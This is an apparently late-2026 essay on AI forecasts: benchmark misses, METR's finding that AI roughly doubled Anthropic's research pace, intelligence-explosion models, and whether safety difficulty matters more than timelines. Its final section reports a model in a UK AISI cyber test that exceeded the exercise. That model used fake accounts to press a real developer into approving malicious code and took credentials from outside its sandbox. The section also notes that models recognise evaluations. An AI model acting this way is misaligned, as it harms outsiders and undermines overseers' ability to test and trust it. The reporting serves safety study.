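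Specialists in AI forecasting have made the same kind of error. Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend, but she soon wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this was too conservative. She had given a 20% chance that the year-end horizon would be under about 15 hours, and a model had passed that level by May.

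### The mathematics forecasts

The largest miss was by the machine-learning researchers, who expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

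LEAP's experts came closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter above 81% for 2040 and another quarter below 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought AI would find problems with known answers much easier than problems that need a new idea.

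Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the rapid progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### The company leaders' record

In 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that leaders of AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of those dates are still in the future, but the dates for some of the leaders' nearer predictions have arrived.

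AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions. By September, five had come due and only one was right, the forecast that AI would win a mathematics olympiad gold medal by 2025. The misses were predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, by Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by the scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

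Only one of the five predictions came true on time, but Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months would arrive in six to 18. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but is nearly right by Todd's standard. The size of the delay is more useful than the number of misses for deciding whether to believe a date of 2027. But a rule based on six-month promises may not work for superintelligence, and Musk's forecast, the only one of the five about general intelligence, was still unfulfilled nine months after its deadline. The ledger is also limited to "the loudest public predictions", which are probably not the most careful ones.

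### Whether slow benchmark forecasts mean a slow AGI forecast

If experts underestimated the tests so badly, it is natural to suspect that 2050 is too late as well. How much too late depends on what kind of mistake they made. In 2025 they thought AI needed about five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, and it needed about one. If they are wrong about AGI by the same factor, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to about five, and AGI arrives around 2031. If they are wrong by the same number of years, it arrives around 2046. (Both corrections may be too large, since by May 2026 the panelists had already seen some of the rise in scores.)

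The smaller correction makes sense if most of the remaining time has little to do with tests. LEAP defines AGI by its ability to do people's jobs, and the data that Naam collected from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is much further behind on jobs than on tests. Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

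That is weaker support for a late AGI date than it seems. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050 even if AI had matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030. Someone who expects such capable AI to have so modest an effect on growth shouldn't expect today's GDP figures to show how close AGI is.

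Skill at one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee skill at another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions were mostly right, including those about chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the predictions about politics and culture were wrong. Predicting when AGI will arrive, as LEAP defines it, takes some technical and some social forecasting, because the system must be on sale and cheap enough as well as capable.

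The AI Futures Project drew a more optimistic conclusion from the 2025 survey. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it noted that the forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which would "naively" put the world on track for that date. But forecasters with later dates had scored just as well. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use LEAP to identify the panelists who are most accurate in the short run and compare their long-range forecasts with everyone else's.

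## The speed-up measured in autumn 2026 and the move to 2027

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts gave a forecast of 2050. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

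Dates like 2027 depend on the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If progress towards AGI instead held steady at twice the speed the panel had assumed, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to 12, and AGI would arrive in 2038.

### A simple model of an intelligence explosion

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With slightly different letters, it is:

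dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵇ × Eᵃ

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. E is research effort. The exponent a sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, Eᵃ/Sᵇ. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as the software improves. Developers have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI does the research, so that E grows in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. Growth then accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is smaller. Good implicitly assumed that a is greater when he argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would cause an explosion.

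Here are the successive doubling times, in months, if the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of S | a = 0.8, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 | a = 0.8, b = 0.5, with effort capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Third | 4.0 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 2.6 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Total | 20.7 | 47.5 | 34.0 |

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 32 months. That is physically impossible, so something outside the equation has to stop the process. With the exponents swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before even though AI is still doing all the research, so full automation isn't enough to cause an explosion.

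The last column adds a limit from scarce computing power. AI can produce enormous quantities of ideas and code, but testing them requires chips. Research effort therefore grows with the software but stops growing at four times its starting level, because no more chips are available for experiments. Progress speeds up for about a year and then slows. Even so, the software becomes 32 times better in less than three years.

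Computing power could also be a milder limit that applies from the start. Suppose that labor and experimental computing matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With computing fixed, ten times as much labor would raise effort only about threefold. In the explosive case, the exponent on AI's labor would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, which is less than b, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the last. (Computing isn't really fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply for AI doubles every seven months.)

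### How strong the loop seemed in September

Nobody knows a and b separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio. Cunningham and colleagues set it at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. With a and b equal, progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than the software improves.

Cunningham and colleagues convert this condition into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score for many benchmarks. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey in spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain comes to only 9% per point,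 and reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

They concluded in September that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the benefit per point seemed to be growing. They also had almost no data on how AI companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI labor. METR was already collecting this kind of data inside Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

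METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up work at a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training runs, staffing and the use of AI.

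The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3.

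Adding the newest unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic released its larger Mythos models, and no other change in pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

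METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. The public can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the question either.

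Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust, though there are some reasons to do so. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

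Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

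### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which benefited OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from AI doing research. The best scores on the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then. Their pace doubled in late 2025 and has looked roughly steady since. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

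This fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers, since a company catching up would show a larger change than the industry as a whole. It doesn't explain why METR still thought AI was the main cause after seeing the internal data. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so there is no public answer to this objection, which is the best one made publicly.

A second alternative is that part of the speed-up came from the size of the Mythos models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, and this fits the points quite well. A jump from training a bigger model shouldn't be extrapolated as if it happened every year, though the faster growth after it would still be a considerable acceleration.

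Tom Davidson's 2023 model included AI's own contribution to research. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he now considers it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He considers three steps in the feedback loop: better AI adds research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

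Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled even though its training computing power didn't grow any faster. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view of the computing limit, that extra labor barely helps without extra chips. It doesn't test the milder view he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

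Davidson also replies to people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If progress doubled without much more research effort, ordinary effort must be producing more than people thought, which strengthens the third step instead. This argument doesn't hold if Anthropic's hiring or experiments also accelerated.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Data from OpenAI gave a separate reason to think that progress had sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code.

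In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it would have in about three and a half years at the old one.

That looks much larger than Anthropic's 1.9, but the two figures measure different things. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published with its own loss curve, that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company's loss and its finished product can therefore improve by different factors.

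The standard capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 note in which METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use the opportunity to produce longer output. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research. Forecasts shouldn't treat a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve as a sevenfold speed-up in capabilities.

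The speed-up may also have a mundane cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released the results of all the delayed work at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research, and the break in the curve falls at about that time. OpenAI could also have used computing power that it had acquired but not yet put into a large pretraining run. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks a theory of AI-driven research has to explain the speed-up better.

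For that to be right, OpenAI's backlog must have been unusually productive, because two more years at the old rate would have lowered the loss by only 0.044. But the old rate may have been low because pretraining was going badly. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, because gains from a backlog would end once it ran out.

### Whether AI can choose its own experiments

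To run the loop without people, AI would have to decide which experiments are worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill, often called research taste, on eight machine-learning problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experienced researchers, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, also took part. At least two of them attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the human standard.

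Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it could typically match a result in less than half the computing time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, so a company could afford many more attempts.

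Scores at the end of the 40 hours have kept doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023. Models are reaching good results much sooner than they used to, but their best results are not improving any faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. Most of the successful ones combined or adapted known methods. The human experts' submissions didn't contain a new component either, though the finding is often taken as a weakness of AI. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something. The experts showed better judgment about noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

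Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with clear scores and quick feedback, so the test doesn't measure the part of taste involved in picking a problem. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

To see how this might affect forecasts, they put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments and that a single chip is a good guide to a whole data centre.

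They also added research taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and does all the research work, the loop now sustains itself for most plausible values of the remaining uncertain input. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The explosion seems to depend on AI replacing nearly all of the human work, which is a much stronger condition than AI doing most of it better than people.

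### How forecasters moved to 2027

Cotra (2026) published her reaction, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the next day. She works at METR but didn't work on its Anthropic report or see the redacted parts. She argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because capabilities come from both better algorithms and more training computing, and only progress in algorithms has accelerated. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

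Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experimental computing. If the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also become harder to find as progress accelerates, so keeping up the new pace takes even more. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase in labor, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

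The match with the staff's reports is only mildly reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and thought it provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in estimating such things. And a tenfold gain is less decisive than it sounds. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores are rising by about 29 points a year. If the whole tenfold gain had come in the past year, it would still average only about 8% per point, roughly half of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. (This is a rough check. Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch's, the benefit per point may have been much larger in recent months, and the 15% assumes that research pays off no better than it used to.)

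The AI Futures Project made its largest revision of the year so far. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. That is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

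They then estimated a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point helps research | July or December 2027 |
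| Davidson's simple model, assuming that a software explosion happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an SAR would arrive before 2029.

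The agreement among the six methods in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic in one form or another, and the group says that METR's report was its largest single reason for changing its forecast. The earliest date also comes from keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, which treats that figure as more certain than it is. When a model gives a measurement a very low probability, and the measurement is as uncertain as METR's, part of the gap between them is probably measurement error. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May as well gives a later date, because it implies slower growth.

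Lifland and colleagues published quickly because the subject is urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had been so far off, which is a reason for them to be cautious about the new one.

Other people's dates moved too, though not always for the same event. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview to expect very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a warning about a possible loss of control, not a median date for superintelligence. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

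Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that dates should move earlier but worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He changed his view less than others did because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal progress. If he is right, part of the sudden shift in November came from forecasters responding late to evidence they already had.

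### Open-ended tasks and slow institutions

The case for 2027 relies heavily on progress on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, and in its November tests of research skills, models did worse where the work required judgment. They designed evaluations that METR's staff didn't find useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

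Epoch AI found the same weakness in November, when it tested models on its own work. No model met the standard for employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's capability index. If models with similar index scores can perform so differently on real work, a faster rise in the index may not mean an equally fast rise in research ability.

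Cunningham and colleagues show how this could stop an explosion from spreading. In one version of their model, the algorithms AI optimises make it increasingly good at optimising algorithms, while its broader abilities improve no faster than before. They also expect growth spurts. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress depends on parts that AI may not be able to improve. Mathematics and programming could therefore have a remarkable year while messier fields progress much more slowly.

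In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also think that how soon AI has its main effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

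This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for the arrival of an SAR, because an AI company can automate its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals, courts or other businesses to change. Slow institutions could still limit the company's revenue and its supply of chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

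The gap on open-ended tasks is the more serious objection to 2027, because an SAR would have to close it. People who expect an SAR in 2027 can reply that models have improved at judgment too, as METR's comparison with the previous year's models showed. They can also argue that enough progress on checkable tasks will produce systems that learn the rest, though nobody has shown that this will happen within a year.

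### What each side expects in 2027

The people who expect an explosion and the people who doubt it both expect AI to improve in 2027, so new records on benchmarks won't settle much. The pace will be more informative. These are the results if the recent trends continue for a year, and if each measure goes back to its earlier trend:

| Measure | Recent trend | Earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's capability index over a year | 29 points | About 15 points |
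| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss over a year | 0.156 | 0.022 |
| Best TasteVal efficiency a year after Opus 5.5, compared with the best human | About 37 times | About 4 times |

If the AI Futures Project is right, we should see the capability index rise faster than its recent trend, because each new model would shorten the time to the next. We should also see Anthropic's researchers lead less and less of the work, and the company prefer a staff of AI researchers to any human team by the end of the year.

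If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has merely caught up with OpenAI's reasoning training, its index should keep rising at about the present rate. If gw is right about the backlog, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its delayed work and spare computing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view suggests that models will keep doing much better at problems with checkable answers than at work like Epoch AI's, and that most organisations will change slowly even if the models change quickly.

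In Davidson's view, progress could accelerate to several times its old pace and then run into a shortage of chips. In the first months this would look the same as an explosion, just as the first two doublings are identical in the explosive and capped columns of the model above.

Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to an SAR by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. An uneventful 2027 would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's current forecast, but much weaker evidence against a forecast of 2029 or 2030.

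## Whether the date matters less than the difficulty of safety

The difference between 2027 and 2030 could decide whether superintelligence turns out well or could hardly matter, depending on how long people need to work out how to make it safe. A system is safe if it reliably does what people intend, which researchers call alignment, or if people can at least stop it when it doesn't. If making it safe takes a century, the work will be unfinished in both 2027 and 2045, but if it takes six months, either date leaves enough time. Several well-known writers on AI risk have argued, in different ways, that this difficulty matters more than the date.

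### The argument for putting difficulty first

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks superintelligence is worth worrying about even if it is decades away. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells his illustration from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. The NZ Herald quotes Russell as expecting superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime", which the newspaper took to mean the next 70 or 80 years, and he admitted that he was probably wrong. As an example of a bad forecast, he cited Lord Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to release it.

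In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) used Russell's analogy of an alien spaceship to answer people who thought AGI was too far off for useful safety work. If astronomers spotted the ship thirty years before it was due to land, people would start thinking about it that day. He thought anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing what work to start and how long before the landing to start it, and that anyone without one was just procrastinating.

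Yudkowsky also doubted that any event would make it clear when to begin work on safety. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected nothing like it for AGI, and thought even the scientists closest to a new technology often believe it is decades away when it is five years away.

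In a 2017 MetaFilter thread about the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a commenter objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because it has been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter has been alive. The essay and the commenter are each right about some of the history. Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, while machine-learning researchers thought AI was about three decades away from mathematics that it did in 2026.

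The point about embarrassment has held up less well. Employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 about being able to slow AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace its progress. It is no longer embarrassing to say that AI might be dangerous, though people still disagree about whether to act on that danger.

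In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it can be easy to see where a technology is heading but very hard to say when it will get there, and that this is true of superintelligence. Developers train modern AI rather than designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what it ends up pursuing, and they wouldn't get a second attempt if a superintelligence had the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a date because they expect the same outcome whenever someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

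The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He argues that nobody has shown that people can control a system much smarter than themselves, and that such control may be impossible. If it is, extra time for safety research wouldn't help.

### A simple model

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking whether people can solve alignment before superhuman AI arrives, instead of "How long until superhuman AI?" The reader didn't expect a satisfactory solution within fifty years and thought serious work was worthwhile even if superhuman AI was a century away.

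This version is easy to turn into arithmetic. Suppose that safety succeeds if researchers solve the problem before superintelligence arrives, and fails otherwise. Suppose also that the problem takes m years to solve on average, with the same chance of a solution in every year. The chance of solving it within t years is then:

1 − e^(−t/m)

Counting from the end of 2026, superintelligence at the end of 2030 leaves four years, and at the end of 2045 it leaves nineteen:

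| Average time to solve the problem (m) | Chance of success by 2030 | Chance of success by 2045 | Gain from the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | Almost 100% | 2 points |
| 3 years | 74% | Almost 100% | 26 points |
| 10 years | 33% | 85% | 52 points |
| 50 years | 8% | 32% | 24 points |
| 200 years | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | None |

The date matters most when safety is moderately difficult. The gain peaks when m is about ten years and shrinks as m gets smaller or larger. Someone who is sure that the problem is easy or nearly hopeless can mostly ignore the debate over whether the date is 2030 or 2045.

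But the date still matters when success is "nearly hopeless." At a difficulty of 200 years, waiting until 2045 raises the chance of success from 2% to 9%, and that increase matters a great deal if failure means that everyone dies. On their own view, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong reason to want a later date, even though they think a fifteen-year delay would usually not be enough. The date is irrelevant to success only in the possibility Yampolskiy raises, and even then people would live longer if superintelligence came later.

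The formula also depends only on t divided by m, so doubling the time available helps as much as halving the difficulty. The better reason for putting difficulty first is that people know even less about it than about the date. Serious forecasts of the date mostly range from one year to several decades, while serious opinions about the difficulty range from solving safety in about a year to never solving it.

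Most people aren't sure of m. For someone who thinks one year, ten years and 200 years are equally likely, the overall chance of success is 44% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 65% if it arrives in 2045. The date matters in this case because the extra 15 years add about 20 points.

### What the model leaves out

Real research builds on itself, but in the model, researchers are as likely to succeed in their first year as in their tenth. If alignment instead takes four steps in sequence, each lasting two and a half years on average, the average total is still ten years, but the chance of finishing by 2030 drops from 33% to 8% and the chance of finishing by 2045 rises from 85% to 94%. If safety work has to happen in sequence, the date matters much more than the table suggests.

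Help from AI, by contrast, makes the date matter less. If automated researchers do ten years' worth of safety work in the final year before superintelligence, m is ten years, and the chance of success becomes 73% for 2030 and 94% for 2045. The gain from waiting then falls from 52 percentage points to 21. In that case, success depends on how long the period of useful automation lasts before something more dangerous arrives. A fast intelligence explosion would shorten that period, which is one reason people worry about the speed of takeoff as well as its date.

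Success can also be partial. Developers might control a system well enough to use it without fully aligning it. They might have a solution but not apply it because it is expensive or a competitor is close behind. They might also believe they have a solution when they don't. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could help its owners seize power, which the model doesn't cover.

### Evidence on how hard alignment is

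Nobody has measured m. What exists is evidence about present systems, and it isn't clear how much of it applies to superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. A blog summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

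Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that rating for METR. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Even if their guess is right, it offers very little reassurance about superintelligence, which by definition won't have limited capabilities to keep it harmless.

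Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also provide direct evidence of misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The conditions weren't typical, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, but a well-aligned model should leave outsiders alone even without such restrictions.

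Newer models have behaved better. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improvements like this come from better training or from models recognising that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. METR (2026) had already warned in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that test recognition might weaken the results of alignment tests.

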